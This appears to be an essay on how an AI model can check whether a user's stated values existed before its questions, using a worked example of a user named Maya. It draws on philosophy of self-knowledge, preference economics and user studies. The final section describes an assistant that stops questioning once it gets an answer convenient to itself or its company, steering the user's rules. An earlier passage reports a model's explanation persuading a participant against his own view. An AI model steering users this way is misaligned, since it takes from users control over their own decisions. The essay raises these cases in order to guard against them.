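An assistant's makers could similarly compare how often users who were asked the question and users who weren't decline evening calls over the following month. If those who were asked declined more often, the question would have changed their behavior as well as their answers. A change in both would be especially easy to mistake for a value the users had always held.

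Repeating the question later is easier, because it needs only Maya. The assistant could ask again the following week, on a day when she hasn't been talking about her daughter or the job, and without reminding her of her earlier answer. If she no longer says "family", a passing influence may have produced her first answer. If she still says it, the assistant can rule out an influence that lasts only as long as a conversation, but not a longer one. The people in Teng and colleagues' experiment still held their altered views two weeks later, and Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise whose effects on people's values were detectable after four weeks.

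The last source of evidence is what Maya said and did before anyone asked. The assistant's question can't have prompted her earlier remark about missing her evenings, but that remark doesn't show that she ranks her family above her career. It would be stronger evidence if she had chosen between the two, for example by turning down a prestigious project last spring and telling the client she wanted to be home in the evenings.

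Suppose this past decision was twice as likely if she had long put her family first as if she were guessing or had made up her ranking during the conversation. With the earlier invented figures, three matching answers in one conversation raised the probability of a prior endorsement from 0.33 to 0.44. Knowing about the project would raise it further, to 0.62. The decision would raise the probability more than all three answers did because today's conversation can't have influenced it.

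Maya's behavior after the conversation is weaker evidence. In the first experiment of *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, Maio et al. (2001) found, as they had predicted, that people act on a value more when the reasons for it are brought to mind than when only the value is. If the assistant has asked Maya why her family matters and she then declines an evening call, she may be acting on reasons that the question brought up.

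Maya's earlier conduct may also conflict with her answer. Bortolotti's *The Epistemic Benefits of Reason Giving* discusses evidence that people who give reasons for their attitudes then report attitudes that don't fit their earlier ones or their later behaviour. So if Maya worked late all spring and now says that family comes first, the conversation may have changed her answer. But she may also have needed the money, or have worked late against her own wishes, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The assistant can't tell which from her calendar alone. It could ask her about those late evenings, but she would be answering the same assistant, in the same conversation, with her daughter still on her mind.

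## Whether a stable answer reports an endorsement or makes one

Comparing Maya's answer with her past helps only if she had an endorsement that morning for the answer to match. Philosophers disagree about what an endorsement is. It could be a state she is already in and can report, a disposition to approve of putting her family first if she thought about it, or a judgment she makes when someone asks. A stable answer shows something different in each case. Most of the philosophical work is about belief, so some of it needs adapting before it applies to what matters to her.

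### Endorsement as an existing state

In *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, Gertler (2011) describes an ordinary stored belief. Someone who once accepted that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark, and can readily recall it, believes it even while thinking about something else. Maya would be in a similar state if she had decided after a bad month last year that her family comes first, and could still recall that decision.

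If endorsement is a state of this kind, a wording-robustness check measures it, and the measurement can be wrong. If Maya misreads one version of the question, her answers will probably disagree, and asking again may help. But her answers could agree and still be wrong if the same influence affected her answer to every version.

The assistant also has to know which state it is trying to measure. Gertler imagines a man, Nick, who grew up believing that spilling salt brings bad luck. He now knows this is a superstition, but whenever he spills salt he has a sense of doom and throws a pinch over his shoulder. If asked whether he believes it, he will weigh the evidence and say no, presumably however the question is worded. Gertler thinks he still believes it, because the idea guides what he does, and that he could find this out by picturing the salt falling and noticing his dread. Other philosophers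 would say an attitude like Nick's isn't a real belief.

Suppose Maya grew up with the idea that a mother should be home by six. She rejected it years ago, but she still feels guilty when she works late. If an assistant asked her to picture her daughter going to bed without her, it would probably bring out the guilt. That may be good evidence of what she feels, but it is poor evidence of what she endorses, since Frankfurt's distinction separates the desires a person has from the ones she wants to act on. Nick's dread may count as a belief even if he would rather not have it, but an attitude Maya would rather not have is hardly an endorsement. Her considered answer is therefore the better guide to what she endorses.

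### Endorsement as a disposition to approve

Many people who put their families first have never told themselves so. The disposition view allows for this. In Gertler's example, most adults believe that there are no bicycles on the moon, though few have ever thought about it. If someone asked, they would say so at once, using things they already know, such as that nobody lives there. Gertler contrasts this with a mere disposition to form a belief. If it is raining, a person sitting near a window is disposed to believe that it is, because she would look outside if asked. But unlike the person asked about the moon, she needs new evidence, so she doesn't believe it until she looks.

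On this view, Maya's stable answer shows that she is disposed to approve of putting family first, but not whether she had that disposition before the conversation. If she says "family" at once, because of evenings she has been missing for months, she is like the person asked about bicycles on the moon. If she says it only after the assistant has pointed out that childhood is short, she is more like the person who looked out of the window. In either case, she might give the same answer to every later version of the question. The assistant would learn more by rereading the conversation and listing what it told her than by asking her again.

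The line between the two cases isn't sharp. Gertler grants that the difference may be a matter of degree, and that someone who realises, after thinking hard, that a claim follows from what she already accepts may have gained new evidence. Maya could take ten minutes to reach "family" using only her own thoughts. It seems fair to call that conclusion hers, but it is much less clear that she held it beforehand.

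If Maya has considerations on both sides, as Zaller and Feldman think most people do on most issues, she may be disposed to approve of the answer "family" when she reflects at her daughter's bedside and "career" when she reflects after a good meeting. Both dispositions could be years old. The assistant therefore has to decide which reflection counts before it can say which ranking she would endorse "on reflection".

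### The dispute over hidden true preferences

Economists have argued about nearly the same problem. When a person's choices change with how the options are presented, many behavioural economists treat some of those choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what she would have chosen without the mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent ranks the options consistently, and the shell distorts that ranking. They think the method makes no sense without this picture, though they don't accuse anyone of literally believing it.

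Infante and colleagues' main example is Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge", would ask what Joe would choose if he had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. So Infante and colleagues imagine "SuperReasoner", who has all of these but is otherwise just like Joe. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he can't work out from this how much weight to give health and pleasure. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he can follow his inclination and take whichever is more prominent without making an error. He could also adopt a fixed ranking for consistency, but then he would have made it up, and it would be odd to say that Joe had held it all along.

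The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in 2016 that one can identify what a person would prefer if he made no mistakes, and that this doesn't require assuming an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks this is enough to conclude that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets. The conclusion rests on an account of what matters most to Joe, "which the agent can affirm or dispute." This idea is appealing for an assistant because Maya can read an account of her values and correct it.

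In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues ask which Joe gets to affirm the account. Joe in front of the mirror isn't hungry and is looking at his waistline, so he affirms the account. Joe in the cafeteria thinks life has room for small pleasures and that one can be too strict about old resolutions, so he disputes it. If he had brought too little money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Letting Joe say which setting brings out his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on the setting. Bernheim and Rangel had the same worry about asking someone to choose between her own conflicting choices.

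This is a strong reply, but it shows only that a hidden ranking need not exist, and sometimes one plainly does. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that people who pay more than they need to for identical electricity have made a mistake, because everyone involved would rather pay less. Hausman's approach also seems reasonable when a person affirms the same account in every setting. If Maya regrets her late nights both at home and at work, and never regrets leaving early, the assistant has decent grounds for saying that family matters more to her. But there may be no ranking to find if she regrets the late nights when she is at home and the missed meetings when she is at work.

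Asking Maya to resolve the conflict could produce an endorsement. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a professional, such as a doctor, who has to decide for a client whose survey answers are inconsistent. They recommend interviews, where possible, in which the client reconsiders the conflicting answers. Infante and colleagues observe that this assumes the client either has consistent preferences or "can be guided to form" them. Similarly, Maya's answer could reveal an endorsement she already held or one she formed in response to the question.

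They suggest a more modest description of what the doctor is doing. Someone who has to act on messy answers can make them consistent so that she can use them, without claiming that the client had the consistent version in mind. An assistant could likewise treat "family first" as a working assumption for one letter.

### Endorsement as a fresh judgment

The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out in 1982 that a person asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war answers by considering the world rather than her own mind, just as she would if asked whether there will be a war. Richard Moran developed the idea in 2001. For him, a belief is a commitment to the truth of something, so a rational person can report what she believes about a subject by considering the subject itself. Philosophers call this feature of belief "transparency."

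Another philosopher, Alex Byrne, turned it into a rule: "If p, believe that you believe that p." To follow it, a person tries to work out whether p is true and, if she concludes that it is, credits herself with believing it. The rule works well even when she is wrong about the world. If she mistakes a neighbour's sprinkler for rain, she is still right that she believes it is raining.

Gertler objects to Evans's method that a person asked what she believes about the weather may have had no belief until she looked. She compares the method to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. Your answer will be true when you give it, but it won't show whether they were wiggling when you were asked. Someone who answers this way has treated the question as a request to form a judgment, so Evans's method can't explain how people know what they already believed.

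Now suppose Maya decides whether she values family over career by considering whether family deserves to come first. She thinks about her daughter's age and what the new job would involve, and concludes that it does. The assistant then asks the question another way. Her daughter's age and the job haven't changed, so she reaches the same conclusion.

A stable answer can come from the reasons for it as well as from a view the person already held, even without any bias or memory of an earlier answer. Someone who has never considered whether 91 is prime will find, if she works it out, that it is 7 × 13, and she will say no however the question is worded. Her answer is stable and correct, though she had no view five minutes earlier.

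The earlier invented calculation left this possibility out. Spacing out the questions gave Maya time to forget an answer she had made up, but forgetting does nothing to an answer that she can work out again. Suppose that she would reach the same judgment three times running with probability 0.80, the same figure as for prior endorsement, and that all four explanations start at 0.25. Three matching answers, spaced out, have these effects:

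| Explanation | Chance of three matching answers | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prior endorsement | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Worked out afresh each time | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Made once and remembered | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Guessing | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The top two explanations stay level however many versions the assistant asks, as long as the reasons in front of Maya stay the same.

Evans's point about beliefs may not extend to values. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, finds it unclear whether Evans thought the method worked for anything but belief. Byrne, in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, argues that it extends to mental states in general, including intentions. Values raise a particular difficulty because a person can judge that something is worth valuing without valuing it. Maya may think that learning the piano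 is well worth caring about and not care about it at all. She could also conclude that a child deserves to come before a career, then realise that she hasn't been living that way. Until she closes that gap, her judgment about what deserves to come first is an unreliable report of what she values.

García Rodríguez, in *Expression and the transparency of belief*, points out that "Do you believe that p?" can be a request to decide whether to believe it or to say whether one already does. "Which matters more to you?" is ambiguous in the same way. Moran (2007), in *Replies to Critics*, calls the two corresponding kinds of self-knowledge avowal, in which a person speaks for her own view by making up her mind, and attribution, in which she describes herself on the evidence, as she might describe someone else. "My family comes first" would normally be an avowal, while "I must put my family first,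 given that I keep turning down trips" is an attribution. Asking a user a series of reworded questions about what matters will mostly produce avowals.

The assistant could find out whether Maya's answer reports an endorsement or makes one by asking, before it invites her to weigh anything, "Had you already decided this before today?" Gertler describes a man in a restaurant who faces a mirrored wall. His companion asks whether he can make out, in the mirror, who is sitting behind him. If he turns round and sees that it is Dr. Smith, he will recognise her in the mirror from then on, and he can no longer tell whether he would have recognised her without turning. Maya may likewise find it hard to say what she thought that morning once she has thought the matter through. Even if the assistant asks first, she could misremember.

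Weighing the reasons can also replace an endorsement Maya already had. Gertler describes Lucy, who has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder. When someone asks how she sees their future, Lucy is worried about money, so she thinks of his poor prospects and says she doubts that they will ever marry. Her reasons for the old belief were better but harder to put into words. After saying this, she may stop believing that they will marry. Gertler based the case loosely on studies by Wilson and Dolores Kraft of how people feel about their partners. If Maya had quietly put her career first for years, for reasons she finds hard to explain, the assistant's question could lead her to say "family" and go on saying it. Her answer would be stable but the opposite of what she had endorsed at breakfast.

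### Whether it matters which came first

Perhaps it isn't a problem if the assistant's questions shaped Maya's answer. She now puts her family first, she can give her reasons, and the decision is about her own job and daughter. People form values by talking to friends, partners and doctors, and they don't normally discount a conviction just because it began in a conversation.

A well-known case in decision theory supports this. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices between gambles. In one, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the other, he preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violated his own theory of rational choice. He redescribed all the gambles as tickets in one lottery, decided that both choices came down to the same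 question, and reversed the second preference. He felt that he had corrected an error. Anyone placing bets for Savage afterward should surely have followed the new preference, even though he had formed it only minutes earlier.

Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, proposes more generally that economists respect people's choices without looking for the preferences behind them. Infante and colleagues add that citizens who know their choices sometimes depend on context might still want the people acting for them to respect those choices. Moran's account also favours taking Maya's answer at face value. If she has made up her mind, she has taken responsibility for the answer, and an assistant that keeps testing it treats her decision as a symptom.

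The opposing reply is that it matters who words the question. Savage redescribed the gambles himself, and we would trust his answer less if the person selling the tickets had done it for him. Infante and colleagues quote a similar argument from Sunstein and Thaler about a cafeteria director. The director can't simply give customers what they would choose for themselves, because they have no firm preferences that "preexist the director's own choices" about how to arrange the counter. An assistant that words the question, gets the answer "family" and then writes the letter is in much the same position. If its question produced Maya's ranking, then in deferring to her it is partly deferring to itself. On this view, the assistant needs some evidence that it didn't prompt, such as Maya having turned down a project last spring.

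Hausman and Brynn Welch focus on how Maya formed her view rather than when. They distinguish rational persuasion, which leaves a person in control of her own evaluations, from shaping, which uses flaws in her decision-making to steer her. Maya keeps control if she says "family" because the assistant reminded her of something she considers a good reason, but she loses some if she says it because "family" came first in the list. Infante and colleagues object that this again imagines an agent who is open to reasons and impervious to everything else. An assistant can use the distinction without believing in such an agent, since Maya would surely agree that the order of a list is no reason to turn down a job. But a reminder about her daughter both gives her a reason and directs her attention away from other reasons, so the distinction doesn't settle the case that matters most here.

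Which reply is better depends on what the assistant does next. If Maya will read the letter before it goes out, her present endorsement is enough. Whenever she formed her view, she can see what the assistant has made of her answer and strike out the sentence about fixed hours. Her present endorsement isn't enough to support a note in the assistant's memory that she has always put her family first, because that is a claim about her past. It also isn't enough if the assistant uses the note to decline a client's evening call next month without asking her. She would have no chance to endorse or reject that decision, and the assistant would be relying entirely on an answer it may have helped to create.

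## Running the check in a conversation

An assistant needs better evidence of what Maya wants if it will decline calls on her behalf than if it will write a letter she reads before it goes out. Two recent research systems use conversation to learn what a person values. One asks people to reflect on a value, and the other never asks about values.

### What existing systems do

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that learns what one user means by a value such as respect. The user looks at a few examples of a simulated agent's behaviour and explains whether each is respectful. A language model then guesses which features she is going by and suggests others she could consider. If this changes her mind, she revisits the examples. Once she says her view is stable, the system picks the example it is least sure about and asks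 her to explain that one too. To judge new behaviour, the model rereads the whole conversation and predicts whether she would call the behaviour respectful.

In the first of two studies, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged an agent that gathered apples near its neighbours' orchards. They disagreed widely about what respect required. One person looked only at whether the agent stayed in its own quarter of the field, while three others each considered seven features. After the conversation, each person labelled 50 examples. The model's balanced accuracy in predicting labels it had not seen was 68%, compared with 59% for a version that skipped the reflective exchange and 50% for guessing. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare, and the corresponding accuracies were 65% and 53%.

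The system ran on GPT-3.5, so a current model might do better. A bigger problem for Maya is that people labelled the examples only after the conversation. Several said the system's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect, so the model may have predicted their labels partly because it had helped shape them. This is not an objection to Blair and colleagues' system, since they want to help people construct preferences. But they test stability by asking the user, which would reveal little about what Maya thought before the conversation. The system also never asks the same question in different words.

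In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) avoided asking about values during the conversations. Twenty people chatted for about a month with a chatbot called Day, whose instructions told it to behave like a good friend and did not mention values. A language model then read each person's chats and filled in a 57-question values survey on their behalf. The participants had also filled it in themselves.

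The model gave the same answer as the person 30.1% of the time, and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. Two sets of random answers would match about 17% of the time and come within a point about 44% of the time, so the model did better than chance, but was not accurate enough to act on. It inferred that one man cared little about wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own survey answers.

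The survey had problems too. Several people said a single word could have flipped one of their answers. One woman struggled to say whether she wanted her country to be "secure and stable" because she thought the phrase made her sound like a Republican.

Another participant had rated his country's security 5 out of 6. The model rated it 2 for him because he had never talked about it. After reading the model's explanation, he decided the model was right. He may have learned something about himself, but not mentioning a subject for a month is poor evidence that someone doesn't care about it. Yun and colleagues think a fluent explanation made him doubt his own view. They recommend that such systems sometimes ask what the user thinks before giving their own interpretation, and Maya's assistant should do the same.

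### A procedure for one user

The assistant could first collect what Maya says of her own accord and then ask her. Suppose she has accepted the promotion and wants the assistant to answer clients' meeting requests by itself when she starts next month. Some clients will want calls in the evening. The assistant could take these steps:

1. Decide whether the answer is worth a question, by comparing the trouble of asking with the harm a wrong guess would do.
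2. Note what Maya has already said and done about evening work without prompting, and when.
3. Write two or three versions of a question that is as close as possible to the decision, and screen them for differences in meaning. Before asking any, write down what each answer would commit her to and how many versions it will use.
4. Toss a coin to choose the first version. If there is time for only one question, use the version that leans away from the answer the assistant most needs to be able to trust.
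5. Wait at least several days before asking the next version, choose a day when the conversation has been about something else, and don't ask for her reasons in between.
6. Store each answer with the exact wording, the order of the options, the date and the topic she had just been discussing.
7. Act, hold back or ask openly. If the answers agree and fit her past behaviour, act on them in a way she can easily reverse. If they conflict, go on consulting her about each call and store no general rule. If she still wants a rule, show her both answers and ask what she makes of them.

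The first step should rule out most checks. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the assistant has misjudged what Maya wants in a letter, and that she would notice and fix the mistake in two minutes. If the assistant doesn't ask, she loses an average of 12 seconds, which is probably less than it takes to read a question with five answers. But if clients ask for three evening calls a week, a question or two is well worth asking, because the same one in ten chance of misjudging Maya could mean about 150 wrong replies over a year, and clients would receive them before she saw them.

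For the third step, the assistant considers four draft questions. It rejects "Should I protect your evenings from clients?" because "protect" favours one side and the question invites a yes. It also rejects "Would you turn down a call from your biggest client?" because Maya could make an exception for that client without contradicting a general preference for her evenings. It keeps the other two, which each begin with something she has said. Both offer the same five answers: the evening at home, the call, neither usually comes first, "I have not settled this", and something else in her own words.

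The coin toss puts the version about her daughter first. The table shows the assistant's record for two possible outcomes.

| | Day 1 | Day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "You've said you miss evenings with your daughter. When a client asks for a weekday evening call, which should usually come first, the evening at home or the call?" | "You've said you want to do well in the new role. When a client asks for a weekday evening call, which should usually come first, the call or the evening at home?" |
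| Topic just before | Her start date | A dentist's appointment |
| If her answers agree | The evening at home | The evening at home |
| If her answers conflict | The evening at home | The call |

### When Maya's answers agree

Maya's first answer followed the emphasis of the question, but her second went against it, nearly two weeks later, when she'd had time to forget the first. If the coin flip had put the version about her new role first, the assistant could have stopped after that answer.

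The assistant also finds an email from last spring in which Maya turned down a project because it involved evening work, which is stronger evidence than either of her answers. It tells her that she chose the evening at home both times, and proposes to decline weekday calls after six and offer the client the next morning. It also offers to send her a list of the declined calls every Friday. She agrees, but asks it to check with her about one client who lives abroad. The list lets her see what the rule does and correct it, which she could not do by answering the two questions.

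The assistant stores the two questions and answers, the email and the rule Maya approved in its memory. It doesn't store "Maya puts family before career", because she hasn't said that in this exchange and another part of the assistant might use it to advise her on whether to apply for a job in another city.

### When her answers conflict

If Maya chooses the call on day 12, the assistant should at first forward each request for an evening call and let her decide. This is safe, but it leaves her with the work she wanted to hand over, so the assistant may eventually need to show her the conflict.

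In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020, revised 2021), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball tested what people do when they see that their choices conflict. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical retirement investments, and 237 returned for a second session two to four weeks later. The students saw the same investments presented in different ways. For example, a 50% chance of entering a gamble with a 50% chance of a prize is the same as a 25% chance of the prize. Among students who attended both sessions, 26.1% of the initial choices that tested this principle were inconsistent.

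The researchers then showed students pairs of their own conflicting choices and asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify choosing differently. Students who thought the choices should match could pick either one. They could also change their minds and keep both choices, or switch both. As a placebo, the researchers mixed in pairs of choices that were already consistent.

Students who attended both sessions made their conflicting choices consistent 46.0% of the time, but changed only 1.9% of the choices that were already consistent. Across the six principles the experiment tested this way, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of those possible at the start to 8.4% by the end of the second session.

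The placebo shows that students didn't change their choices just because someone asked about them. It doesn't rule out that they felt pressure to be consistent, because the choices in the placebo pairs were already consistent. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that any method of this kind creates demand effects. They also regret one word in their instructions, which told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. They recommend "and", because "but" suggests a mistake.

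The students did not remove every inconsistency. One principle was that a later choice between a safer and a riskier investment should not depend on whether the person had first given up a guaranteed income to reach it. The violation rate was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Some students may have cared about what they had given up, although a simple model of this did not fit their choices. If students had revised their choices only to please the researchers, these violations would probably have fallen too.

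Reviewing answers doesn't always make them more consistent. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund, in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, had 96 students evaluate six real-money gambles in two ways. In one task, they stated the most they would pay to play a gamble, or to avoid it if it involved a loss. In the other, they chose between the gamble and its average value in cash. At the end, they reviewed all twelve decisions together and could change any of them.

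Of the 96 students, 77 changed at least one answer, yet the two tasks still gave different results. Among the 32 who did the pricing task first, 75% gave a final price below $16 for an 80% chance of winning $20, which is worth $16 on average. But in their final choices, 59% preferred that gamble to $16 in cash. At least 34% must therefore have done both, even after seeing the two answers together.

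Some of the students may have had a good reason to keep their conflicting answers. Harbaugh and colleagues point out that people had to pay for the gamble in the pricing task and could lose that money, whereas in the choice task they could win something but not lose anything. But the students also had to find the conflicts among twelve answers themselves, while Benjamin and colleagues put the two conflicting choices on one screen and described how they differed. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much this mattered. Still, if an assistant only invites Maya to look over her stored answers, she may change a few and leave the conflict in place.

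The assistant should therefore quote both answers without suggesting that either is wrong. It could write: "On the 1st, I mentioned your daughter and you chose the evening at home. On the 12th, I mentioned your new role and you chose the call. Does it make sense for these to differ, or should one answer cover both?" She can then choose the evening at home for both, the call for both, different answers for different situations, or "I don't know yet".

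Suppose Maya says the answers should differ. The assistant asks what the difference depends on, and she explains that her daughter goes to bed at eight. She wants to be home before then but doesn't mind taking a call afterwards. The assistant can now decline calls between six and eight and accept later ones, which is more useful than a ranking of family and career. Her two answers conflicted because the question covered the whole evening without separating the hours before and after bedtime.

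She might also say "I don't know yet". The assistant then goes on forwarding the requests, and her decisions over the next few weeks may show whether she follows a pattern. The assistant shouldn't keep asking until she produces a rule.

In a third case, she chooses the evening at home for both. The assistant could then decline the calls, but would still need to decide how to describe her answer in its memory.

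Before settling on a general rule, the assistant could also ask Maya about a particular call. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck in which people selected principles for making choices and later saw that some of their own choices broke them. They revised the choice 47% of the time, dropped the principle 13% of the time and left the conflict alone 37% of the time. If Maya says that evenings at home come first and then wants to accept a call at seven, accepting it may be a lapse, or the rule may be too simple, so the assistant shouldn't assume that she would keep the rule.

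### A considered view, not a prior one

When Maya resolves the conflict, she can see both reminders and knows how she answered with each. Her new answer is therefore better evidence of her considered view than either of the first two. It is not good evidence of what she thought before day 1, because she reached it using material from the assistant's questions.

When the students revised a conflicting choice, they said in 45.7% of responses that they had made a mistake at first, and in 38.4% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues treat both explanations as support for the revised choice, which makes sense because they want to get closer to what people would choose if they had thought fully and made no errors. But a student whose wants had changed had not held the revised preference all along. Even a student who said she had made a mistake was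 explaining her earlier choice after the questions had given her a new way to look at it.

The second session also suggests that reconsidering did not simply uncover fixed preferences. In the first session, the median number of inconsistencies fell from 6 to 2. When students returned, their new choices were less consistent than at the end of that session but more consistent than at the start. The researchers doubt that students were relying on memory, since four-fifths of them faced different sums of money the second time. They think the students had learned to try harder to be consistent.

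Students' reconsidered choices were also only slightly more repeatable than their initial ones, matching across the two sessions 72.2% of the time, compared with 68.1%. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, and it supports the view that students were moving towards the same preferences each time. But more than a quarter of the reconsidered choices still differed a few weeks later, partly because most students were then choosing between different sums.

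For the same reason, the assistant should record the date of Maya's reconsidered answer and note that she gave it after seeing two conflicting ones. It can decline evening calls based on that answer for now, and ask again when her job or her daughter's bedtime changes.

### What the check costs Maya

The research methods take far longer than most people would tolerate from an assistant. The conversations in the two studies by Blair and colleagues lasted about 16 and 18 minutes on average, even though the researchers limited how many times people could repeat each stage. The students in the investment experiment spent roughly an hour on each session's survey and received $40.25 per session. Some students who declined to rank their options complained that they were tired.

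Maya's two questions take less than a minute, but an assistant that checked one value a week this way would ask her 104 questions a year. She might start picking the first answer to get rid of the questions, and her answers would then look stable if the same option always came first. It would be better to keep the check for standing rules like the one about evening calls.

The second question may also sound like "Are you sure?" A parent who has said she wants to be at home with her daughter could reasonably resent an assistant that seems to doubt it. The assistant can make this less likely by explaining that it doubts its own question: "The way I asked last time may have affected your answer, so I'd like to ask in a different way." This is true, but it also tells her that the assistant is testing whether her answer will change.

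Concealing the test would avoid that problem. The students in the gambling experiment didn't know they would evaluate the gambles a second way or that they could revise their answers, so they had no reason to prepare consistent answers. But they had agreed to take part in an experiment, whereas Maya may tell her assistant things because she thinks it is only helping with her calendar.

The month of chats with Day shows how users might react. One participant said that Day had seemed like a person but had been taking notes in the background, which she called "sneaky" even though she had agreed to join a study. In the survey at the end, 70% of participants said they had not felt uneasy about seeing an AI analyse their conversations, but 85% were concerned about companies building profiles of people's values.

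Yun and colleagues argue that users should be able to see and limit what such a system infers about them, and to withdraw their consent. They add that the records also include people who never consented, as when a participant talks about her mother's politics. Maya's daughter is in the same position. The assistant needs to record that she came up before a question, but it doesn't need to keep the details of what Maya said about her.

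A reasonable compromise is to ask permission once and not announce each test. When Maya sets up the assistant, it could explain that it sometimes asks about the same thing twice, in different words and on different days, before it makes a rule for her. She could refuse, and could look at the stored answers whenever she liked. She probably wouldn't be thinking about this when a question came up weeks later. Her answers would be a little less spontaneous than in a concealed test, but she would have no reason to feel deceived if she noticed the repetition.

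The assistant must also avoid stopping as soon as it gets a convenient answer. Suppose accepting every call is easier for the assistant, and it asks up to three versions of the question but stops when Maya says "the call". If she has no view and picks between the two options at random, it will get that answer 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). Even if she chooses the evening at home 80% of the time, it will get "the call" 48.8% of the time (1 − 0.8³), assuming her answers are independent. The assistant would then record a sincere answer that it got by asking until Maya gave it.

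This is why the procedure fixes the number of versions before the first question and keeps every answer. The company should also check whether its assistant reopens some answers more often than others. If the assistant points out a conflict only when a user's latest answer means more work for the assistant or less business for the company, it will push users' rules in one direction even though it words every question fairly.
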